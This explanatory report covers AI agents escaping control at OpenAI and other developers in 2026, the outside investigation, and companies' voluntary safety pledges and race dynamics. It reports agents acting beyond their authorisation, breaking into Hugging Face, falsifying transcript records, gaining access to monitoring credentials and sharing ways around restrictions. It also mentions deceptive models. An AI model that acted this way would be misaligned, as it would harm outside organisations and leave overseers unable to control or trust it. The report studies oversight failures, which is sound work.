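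The harm was limited. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into an application run by another company's customer and used a few accounts on other services. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

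However, Hugging Face's own response, not OpenAI's monitoring, limited the harm at the company. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Many of the agents' runs also ended on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. As an AI company with AI-assisted security, Hugging Face was unusually well prepared, and Booth points out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have done much more damage. The harm was also limited because the agents were trying to raise a test score and had no particular reason to destroy anything.

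METR's conclusion from the spring holds up fairly well, although the July agents were not quite a rogue deployment as METR defines it, since OpenAI's staff had started the runs and knew they were in progress. Once OpenAI treated the matter as an emergency, it got control within days. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything using that family of research models, though it found one more copy on 29 July.

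The weak point was the assumption that somebody would be investigating. On 5 July OpenAI treated the problem as a broken service, so it repaired the service and restarted the same tests. Even if the repair was competent, the response failed because OpenAI had misunderstood the problem.

While inside OpenAI's systems, the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool, Axios reports. OpenAI has not reported that the agents used these to interfere with the tool. But a system trying to avoid its overseers would have an obvious reason to do so, which is why the next emergency response may not go as well.

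### What the outside investigators could examine

Nearly all of this evidence of detection comes from OpenAI. The company says CrowdStrike, a security firm working on its response, validated key findings, but the independent investigation was about a different subject.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data each time. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sightings in May and the alert on 19 July. Almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, and its planned fixes. The three could therefore report in detail on what the agents did and why, but not on why OpenAI took so long to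 stop them.

There were other restrictions:

- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning.
- The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away.
- They could ask for data from OpenAI's systems but could not search those systems themselves.

Wijk and colleagues state that their report notes any other removal by OpenAI that was important to their conclusions. Their only payment was about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, and they praise the company's openness. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators after the next incident, and that this worry influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less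 reason to worry about this.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read, so they relied on AI agents to do most of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself played a small part in the attack. The investigators noticed no cases of it lying to them, but were not confident that they would have spotted one. Anyone who monitors AI agents on this scale, including the developers, will face a similar difficulty.

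OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Every case they found was a small and obvious test, and the agents' preparations were still visible in the transcripts. OpenAI's monitors may use a different set of records, which could explain the discrepancy. If they don't, agents have already altered some of the evidence that monitoring depends on.

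The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations into the root causes of incidents like this one. They would presumably start with the questions that the existing investigation left out.

Outsiders might never have heard about the May and June warnings if the agents had stayed inside OpenAI. The LessWrong commentary *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* calls the hack "highly fortunate" because it argues that nobody would otherwise know about OpenAI's internal failures. That is slightly overstated, since the day before OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, it had announced that it had shut down a different internal deployment that had escaped its sandbox. But it published the full sequence of missed warnings only after another company had been attacked and the FBI was involved.

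### Anthropic and Meta

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had hacked outside companies during security tests. Meta disclosed one case, in which its model was instructed to hack a fictitious company inside a test environment but instead broke into a real company whose website used the same name. Both developers blamed Irregular, a contractor that helped run the tests, for mistakenly leaving them connected to the internet. Anthropic's staff, like OpenAI's, did not notice at first, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

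These cases are weaker evidence of rogue AI than the Hugging Face attack, because Meta's model may have been doing roughly what it was told, but to the wrong target. They still show a failure of monitoring, since a model in a supposedly closed test should not be able to attack a real business without anyone noticing. They also show that rival developers can overlook the same weakness. One contractor's error exposed two of them, so their precautions were less independent than they looked from outside.

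In April, Anthropic disclosed that an internal copy of its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access. Booth writes that the company found out when the model emailed one of its researchers, who was having lunch in a park. In the AISI test mentioned earlier, an Anthropic model created online profiles and used them to press a software developer to approve malicious code, but the developer refused.

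In several of the best-known cases, the person or company affected noticed the problem or stopped it. These cases probably make company monitoring look worse than it is, because incidents that a monitor blocks in the first minute are rarely reported. METR did find that monitors had caught many such cases. The share of serious unauthorised actions that developers catch before anyone outside is affected would settle the matter, but no one has published it.

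### What the companies changed

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a tool-using model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in the class of Astra, then its next planned release, the requirement covers every use with tools. Staff receive the most severe alerts at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company is also setting clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It eventually wants severe alerts to trigger an automatic shutdown.

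The 30-minute rule is probably the most important of these changes because responders now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they let it continue because they saw no need to stop it. The rule will be hard to keep if false alarms are common, since each one that takes more than half an hour to resolve interrupts expensive work. OpenAI will then have to make its monitors very accurate or accept frequent interruptions.

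OpenAI also delayed Astra and paused one type of training on its latest models. Its largest planned run of that type was still on hold in late August. Michael Dalton, one of its security engineers, said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios. Anthropic stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems after its own disclosure, and later built the blocking tool described earlier. It also called for shared standards for how developers build and secure test environments. Irregular says it has fixed its mistake and is developing such standards.

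As Hanson, Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, a failure did limited damage and the companies then spent money to prevent another. But OpenAI had already had a small, early failure in May, when agents were going online without permission and had not yet broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not learn the lesson until a larger failure followed.

It is too early to know how well the new monitoring works. The Next Web describes wiki accounts that appeared to belong to AI agents. The accounts shared ways around restrictions and set up backup pages when moderators deleted their work. About half had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from the cloud service that OpenAI uses. The link is tentative, because anyone can name an account after an AI company and the cloud service has many other customers. OpenAI's monitoring did not bring the episode to light.

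Researchers doubt that tighter security will be enough on its own. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, with current systems, developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that better security controls won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a nonprofit, told Booth that the world should prepare for even the best practices to fall short.

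In July, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to find a way to slow AI development if progress becomes too rapid, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The letter shows concern about the pace of development but is little evidence of how well the companies monitor their models. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but their public statements after the incidents suggested that they expected to continue developing the technology after updating their testing procedures.

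## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety promises?

AI companies have kept some of their safety promises and have broken, reinterpreted or withdrawn others. They have mostly kept promises to run tests, join a forum or publish a policy, but their record is worse on promises that could delay a model. Between August 2025 and February 2026, xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own safety limit, critics accused OpenAI and Google of skipping steps that their policies required, and Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause development. The best counterexample is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve a model that had done badly in alignment tests.

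| Pledge | What companies promised about loss of control | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | To test new public models for risks such as self-replication, and to protect unreleased weights | Nobody in particular | No stated penalty |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | To set limits on severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model that they cannot keep within them | The company, with outside help if it wants any | No stated penalty |
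| Companies' own safety frameworks, since 2023 | Usually, to add safeguards when tests show a dangerous capability | The company | Reputation, plus fines in California if the company breaks the framework it published under state law |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, September 2026 | To monitor models in training and use, and to ensure that they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | An internal team, an external auditor and a board committee | No stated penalty |

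### The White House commitments of 2023

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* mentions loss of control only as something to test for. Companies promised to "red-team" new models, or attack them to find weaknesses, with significant attention to the models' hacking ability, what they could do with tools, and their capacity "to make copies of themselves". They also promised to restrict which employees could access unreleased model weights and to set up programmes for detecting insider threats.

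The testing promise covered major public releases but not models that a company used only internally, like the one behind the Hugging Face intrusion. The companies also didn't say what they would do if they found that a model could copy itself.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, made the first full attempt to check compliance. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and scored all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They searched only what each company had published up to the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. A company got a point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met.

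Two of the researchers scored every combination separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. They attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording. Scoring a promise to "protect children" or "advance privacy" seems to require a good deal of interpretation.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, then Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. If they are right, the first group's higher scores partly reflect which companies were willing to sign early. The study can't show whether any company changed its behavior because it signed.

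Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report that 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, and that the best three (Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) met two of the three indicators. The average score is 17% in the paper's abstract but 23% in its results. Palantir accounts for the whole difference, because it scores zero in the introduction but gets full marks in the results table. Either average is poor for a commitment that bears directly on rogue AI, since a developer can't monitor or shut down a stolen copy of its model.

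Testing was patchy too. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had documented red-teaming that covered every risk on the White House list, including self-replication.

A company with a low score may have kept its promises without publishing evidence, since only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. Companies also had a good reason not to describe their weight security in detail, because doing so would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they point out that at least one company had published evidence on each of the weight-security indicators, so the others could probably have said more.

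Scores could also be too generous. The average for watermarking and similar labels was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or images got the points automatically. The researchers gave credit for a step in the right direction even when the company was doing something contradictory elsewhere. Actual compliance could therefore be higher or lower than 53%, which measures only how much an outsider could confirm.

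OpenAI's first-place ranking did not indicate how well it would monitor its own agents in 2026, because none of the 30 indicators covered the monitoring of agents inside the company. Nobody had asked companies to promise such monitoring in 2023.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to assess how close its models were to those thresholds. In the extreme, each company would undertake "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risk below them.

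This promise was much stronger than the White House one because it included stopping, and because the word "develop" covered models the public never sees. But the companies set their own thresholds, and the text doesn't mention loss of control, so each company also decided whether to count that as a severe risk. They promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in checking.

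Anyone could check one part of compliance by looking on the companies' websites for the frameworks, which were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By then four more companies had joined, bringing the total to 20, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from early 2025, lists 12 that had published a framework. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

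Some of the 12 had barely met the deadline. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI's first version was mostly placeholders, and a fuller one followed six months late. A completion rate of 60% is low for a promise that required a company to write a document about itself. Mistral's absence is particularly awkward because it publishes open-weight models, which it can't monitor after release.

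In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed similar pledges under a state-backed Chinese industry alliance, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including with "alignment checks". DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but hasn't published the results, so it would get no credit for these tests on a scorecard like the one for the White House commitments.

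### Following rules that they wrote themselves

A published safety framework is only useful if the company follows it. The most recent outside assessment of whether companies do is Gallagher's 2026 review for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies. The review's cases show what happens when a rule gets in the way of a release. They can't be used to estimate how often companies comply, because the group looks for breaches and the review leaves out releases that followed the rules.

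xAI's case is the simplest because it involves a number. In August 2025, the company adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI explained that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. This is a weak excuse. A coding model often works as an agent, and an agent that misreports what it has done is harder to control than a chatbot that does so. xAI later released another model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, with a score of 49%. Perhaps the limit had made xAI improve the model's honesty, or perhaps xAI had tuned it to pass this one test.

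The February 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity, was about the wording of the company's safety framework. OpenAI wrote at the start of the model's safety report that it was activating the safeguards for that rating, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI called the framework "ambiguous", but the analysts Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler both concluded that it was not.

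OpenAI reads the missing safeguards as applying only to models that can also work independently for long periods. Gallagher reports that OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure this ability. If so, even on OpenAI's reading, the safeguards depend on a finding the company can't reliably make, and it can keep releasing models without them while it lacks such a measure.

Google's case, from the same month, is mainly about disclosure. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". It then released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that Google had run additional ones and found the update safe to launch. A week after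 the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. Google may well have done the testing, but its customers had no way to tell.

In each of these cases, the company interpreted the rule, applied it and then judged the complaint. An independent auditor could have settled the xAI case in minutes, but the OpenAI case would have needed someone with the authority to interpret the framework before the model's release.

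### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Gallagher judged Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to be the strongest safety commitment any frontier developer had made. Anthropic committed to pause if a model reached a specified capability before specified safeguards were in place. In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, gave a reason that on its face has little to do with money. He wrote that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Tests for dangerous capabilities often give borderline results, so somebody has to decide whether a model has crossed the line. If crossing it means stopping work while competitors carry on, everyone involved has a reason to hope the model hasn't. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic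 made any unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

In July 2024, the critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing firms that pay for frontier models would not tolerate a costly pause. Gallagher, who quotes them, thinks the policy failed because it bound only Anthropic, and expects the other developers to follow the company's example.

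Gallagher and Kaplan therefore agree about what went wrong but differ over the remedy. On the remedy, Karnofsky's argument supports the critics more than it supports Anthropic. The pressure he describes exists because the company that would have to pause also decides whether a pause is due. Giving that decision to an outside evaluator would remove much of the pressure and keep the pledge. It wouldn't reduce the company's losses from pausing, however, and a company that expected to lose its place in the market might still refuse to commit to a pause.

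His account also makes the earlier record harder to interpret. If a strict rule leads people to treat doubtful results as safe, a company can have a clean compliance record even though it released models that should have triggered the rule. An outsider who saw only the published conclusions couldn't tell whether this had happened.

The new version is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds. Signatories may let their approach "evolve" as long as they publish their reasons, and Anthropic's staff were unusually frank about theirs. But it is unclear whether this allows a company to drop the central promise, and the signatories created no body that could decide.

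### The accord of September 2026

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is the first of these pledges to deal directly with rogue AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), besides the external auditor and the board committee, it calls for controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. It also calls for an internal team to check that the controls work and that problems get fixed.

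Companies should also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The summer's incidents evidently prompted this clause. By the time of the signing, Anthropic had reported a fourth case of its models entering other organisations' systems. The clause is the hardest to keep because developers can't currently guarantee that agents will stay inside a test environment. Even a careful company will have broken it if another agent escapes.

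The accord's provisions for checking companies are clearly better than those of the earlier pledges, which left checking almost entirely to the companies themselves. But Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An auditor who examines only the controls a company has chosen can give it a good report even when important controls are missing.

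The White House also announced no means of enforcement. Duball reports that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad uses of AI, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which normally pursues companies for misleading the public. The agencies he named would go after somebody who misused a model, but would have little reason to act against a developer that had failed to hire an auditor. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risk.

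The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of its independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

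None of these deadlines had passed by early December, so it is too soon to say whether the companies will meet them. The accord only partly follows the advice that Wang and colleagues drew from the White House commitments, which was to make pledges precise, fit them to each company's business and let the public verify them. It sets precise deadlines but doesn't define a good control or a thorough audit. It gives Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, the same duties as Anthropic. The roadmap is the only item on the list that a company has to announce, and the auditor's findings go to the board.

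### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

The strongest evidence that a company's own standards can restrain it appeared the day before the accord. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

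These traits would make an AI likely to go rogue, and OpenAI found them before release in a model it expected to sell. Customers and regulators could not have known about the test results, so OpenAI could probably have released the model without an immediate scandal. This is close to the best evidence that defenders of self-regulation could ask for, and it counts against the prediction that companies will drop any standard that becomes inconvenient.

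It is less clear how far this case generalises. OpenAI made the decision two months after its agents had broken into another company, while journalists, politicians and lawyers were watching. Another bad incident would have been extremely damaging, and a company under less scrutiny might have decided differently. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. And OpenAI had set the standard itself, so it could have changed it, as Anthropic changed its own.

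A company that shelves a release may still use the model internally. This matters for preventing rogue AI because the July agents did their damage without ever being released as a product. OpenAI's decision protected its customers from a badly aligned model, but it would protect everyone else only if OpenAI also restricted what the model could do inside the company.

### Do promises prepare the way for law?

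Voluntary promises might be worth having even if companies often break them, because they could make better laws possible. Wildeford made this argument from the Paris summit in February 2025, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. Legislators find it hard to write good rules for dangers nobody has much experience with, and a bad rule can do harm for decades. If companies have already tried a practice, legislators know it is workable before they require it. Wildeford compares this with aviation, where airlines adopted standards through their own associations and regulators later built on them.

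Promises can also acquire legal force without new legislation. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often consider what similar companies do. Once most developers monitor their agents in a certain way, a developer that doesn't will find it harder to convince a court that it took reasonable care. Wildeford makes this argument, drawing on work by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think existing law could apply to an AI system that pursues its goals in harmful ways. This approach is untested for broken AI safety pledges. According to Duball, the class action over the Hugging Face intrusion relies on a California statute against computer fraud.

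Wildeford doesn't think promises are enough by themselves. He notes that companies can withdraw them at any time, often with few consequences. In 2018, after staff protests, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the promise in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical situation. Wildeford also worries that AI is moving too fast for the usual progression from promise to law, which took decades in aviation.

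His argument has held up better on speed than he feared it would. Companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, and Zhang and colleagues show how quickly governments took up the idea. The EU's Code of Practice followed in July 2025, and California and New York enacted laws that September and December, respectively. All three call for developers to write and carry out a framework for severe risks, including loss of control. Legislators probably would not have settled on this design so soon if companies hadn't already been using it.

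The laws mostly adopted the form of the companies' frameworks, though. Gallagher points out that they give the frameworks legal weight but leave the companies to decide what goes into them and to verify their own compliance. Just before California's law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy it. This was much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, because it defined levels of risk but didn't tie any binding safeguards to them. The state could enforce this vaguer document, but Anthropic could still drop the stricter policy whenever it liked, and it relaxed that policy a few weeks later.

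Anthropic had supported the California law, so hostility to regulation can't explain this. Any company with competent lawyers will promise less once somebody can hold it to the promise. The courts could have the same effect, because developers that expect judges to treat common practice as the standard of care have a reason to keep that practice modest. Dean Ball, a policy analyst cited by Gallagher, considers the flexibility of California's law arguably a strength because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to set the best standards. He may be right about the technical details, but a law that only requires companies to follow their own frameworks rewards the company with the least demanding one, unless someone outside the company sets minimum requirements for frameworks.

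## Can competing companies hold one another to a safety promise?

Competing companies can hold one another to a safety promise if they can detect a breach and penalize it enough to outweigh the gains. The AI industry's existing pledges give companies little ability to do either. Since the summer of 2026, several developers have proposed slowing down together, but they have no agreed way to measure compliance, and antitrust law may forbid part of the plan.

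### Why a careful company might hurry

A company that wants safety may still underinvest in it, for two reasons. Other people bear part of the harm if its AI goes rogue, so precautions are worth less to the company than to society as a whole. And if it spends an extra month on testing, a rival can use that month to take its customers.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged the pressure from rivals in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research moving forward". But he stressed that he did not think the field as a whole should greatly accelerate such research.

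An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Two companies are about to release a model each, and each can either test carefully or hurry. The table gives one company's payoffs, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 6 | 2 |
| Company hurries | 8 | 3 |

Hurrying raises the company's payoff from 6 to 8 if the rival is careful, and from 2 to 3 if the rival hurries. Hurrying is the better choice either way, so both companies hurry and get 3 each, although they could have had 6 each if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies in July.

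Suppose the two companies promise to be careful and accept a fine for breaking the promise. A company whose rival is careful earns an extra 2 by hurrying, so the promise holds only if the chance of detection times the fine exceeds 2. The fine has to be above 4 if the chance of detection is 50%, and above 20 if it is 10%. A fine of 20 is more than twice what either company can earn here and perhaps more than it could pay. Without better detection, therefore, no fine the companies can afford may be large enough to make them keep the promise.

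Companies can sometimes hold each other to a promise without fines if they face the same choice repeatedly and each threatens to hurry for good once the other has hurried. A company that breaks the promise then gains an extra 2 in that round but loses 3 in every later one. With these payoffs, the promise holds as long as both companies see at least a 40% chance of another round each time. But they have to notice breaches quickly, and no single round can matter so much that the winner stops caring about the next. A company that expects self-improving AI to decide the whole contest has less reason to worry about retaliation.

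The payoffs also cover only the two companies. If both could hurry and still get 7 each, they would prefer that to being careful together and neither would want a promise, even though the harm to outsiders might be just as large. An agreement between companies can solve the problem they create for each other, but they have no similar reason to solve the one they create for other people.

### What happens with more teams and more information

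*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

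Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The calculation is simplest when there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each race it takes from a rival this way is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut has only added to the risk of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

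s = μ / (e × n).

Here n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ is how much skill matters relative to cutting safety. If μ is at least e × n, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n), which rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It falls as μ rises, because cutting safety is then a poor substitute for skill.

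The result depends on what teams know about each other's capability. If teams know only their own, the weak ones take risks to compensate. If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team divided by e, so closer races are more dangerous. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a case in which μ is 2, which makes dropping all precautions worth half the full range of capability.

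| Teams | Enmity (e) | Disaster if no capabilities are known | Disaster if each team knows its own | Disaster if all teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this table, extra teams always add danger, and the race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Elsewhere in the model, extra teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, increasing the number of teams from two to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%. When both enmity and μ are low, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

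These results assume that one winner takes everything, that precautions always slow a team down, and that teams can't make agreements. If customers pay more for a safer product, or if several companies can share the market, teams have less reason to cut safety. However, teams in this model cut safety even though the winner loses everything it hoped to gain if a disaster happens. Making companies bear all the harm they cause would therefore not be enough to stop a race like this one.

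The result about information challenges the case for transparency, but it concerns what teams know about each other's capability. It doesn't show that companies behave worse when rivals can see their precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Frontier developers now test each other's products within hours of release, so they are closer to the case in which every team knows the others' capability.

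### When pledges work

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a later model that allows for agreements. It simulates a population of 100 developers that compete in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing best. Careful developers give up some of their winnings in every round of work. Careless ones give up nothing and work faster, but they risk a disaster that destroys their own winnings.

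How dangerous carelessness is decides whether anybody needs to intervene. When skipping precautions makes a developer 50% faster, the formulas give three ranges:

- Below a 33% risk of disaster, developers do better as a group if they all take the risk, and they do take it.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would do better as a group if they were all careful, but carelessness spreads anyway.
- Above 78%, carelessness is so risky that developers choose to be careful without any rule.

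A rule is needed only in the middle range. In related work with more than two competitors, the top range, where fear of disaster alone makes developers careful, disappeared as the number of competitors grew.

Han and colleagues then compared two rules. The first punishes every careless developer by slowing it down. If the punishment was strong and put little burden on whoever imposed it, this rule made developers careful when the danger was in the middle range, but also when it was low and the group would have gained from taking risks. The second rule lets developers choose whether to pledge, and punishes only those that break their pledge. Under this rule, developers refused to pledge and took risks when the danger was low, but were mostly careful when it was high.

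In the main version, developers that are willing to pledge hurry when their competitor refuses. Refusing therefore brings no advantage in the middle range, because a developer can't exploit a careful rival without making the same promise. Outcomes were similar when the willing developers stayed careful even if their competitor refused.

The punishment is essential. When it slowed the punisher as much as the offender, some developers pledged and then cheated. Han and colleagues describe their pledges as binding, and closer to law than to the voluntary codes that industries usually write. The pledges AI companies have made carry no stated penalty, so this model gives no reason to expect them to work. In the model, every breach is also noticed, whereas OpenAI's own staff took weeks to understand what their agents were doing.

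The case against punishing all risk-taking is weaker for rogue AI than the model suggests. In the model, a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk, which is why the group can be better off accepting a 30% chance of one. Suppose each disaster also did outsiders harm worth nine times the prize. Risk-taking would then benefit developers and outsiders as a whole only if the chance of disaster was below about 3%. A blanket rule can still do harm, because much AI development carries less risk than that and regulators can't easily tell which. But companies that are free to opt out of a pledge will decide based on their own losses, which may be a small part of the total.

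### Asking the government for a way to slow down

The employees who signed the July 2026 letter mentioned earlier, "Pacing the Frontier", urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They did not ask their companies to promise anything. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed within about a day. Willison (2026) gives a count of 1,324 on 2 August.

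The letter's signatories wanted the means to slow down if necessary, not an immediate slowdown. OpenAI backed the letter in similar terms, saying in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it expected the world to need to pace AI "at some point in the future". By September the tone was more urgent, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who believed they could not safely slow the race on their own.

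Two companies did slow down on their own. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training in August. OpenAI later disclosed that it had also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of a new generation of models by six weeks and said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, describes both OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's delay.

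Companies in the payoff example would never do this, so the example is too pessimistic in some respect. OpenAI's pauses are easier to explain, because a company whose agents have just attacked a stranger's servers has more to lose from hurrying. Anthropic's delay looks more like restraint for its own sake, but it was only six weeks, and a short delay is much easier for a company to accept than an open-ended one. Neither company claimed it could keep this up alone. Pachocki wrote in September that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace "until shared safety bars are established", and suggested that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce those bars.

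That month, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was considering a coordinated pause with rival labs, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Siddiqui notes that competitors might be hard to persuade.

### A common limit on capability

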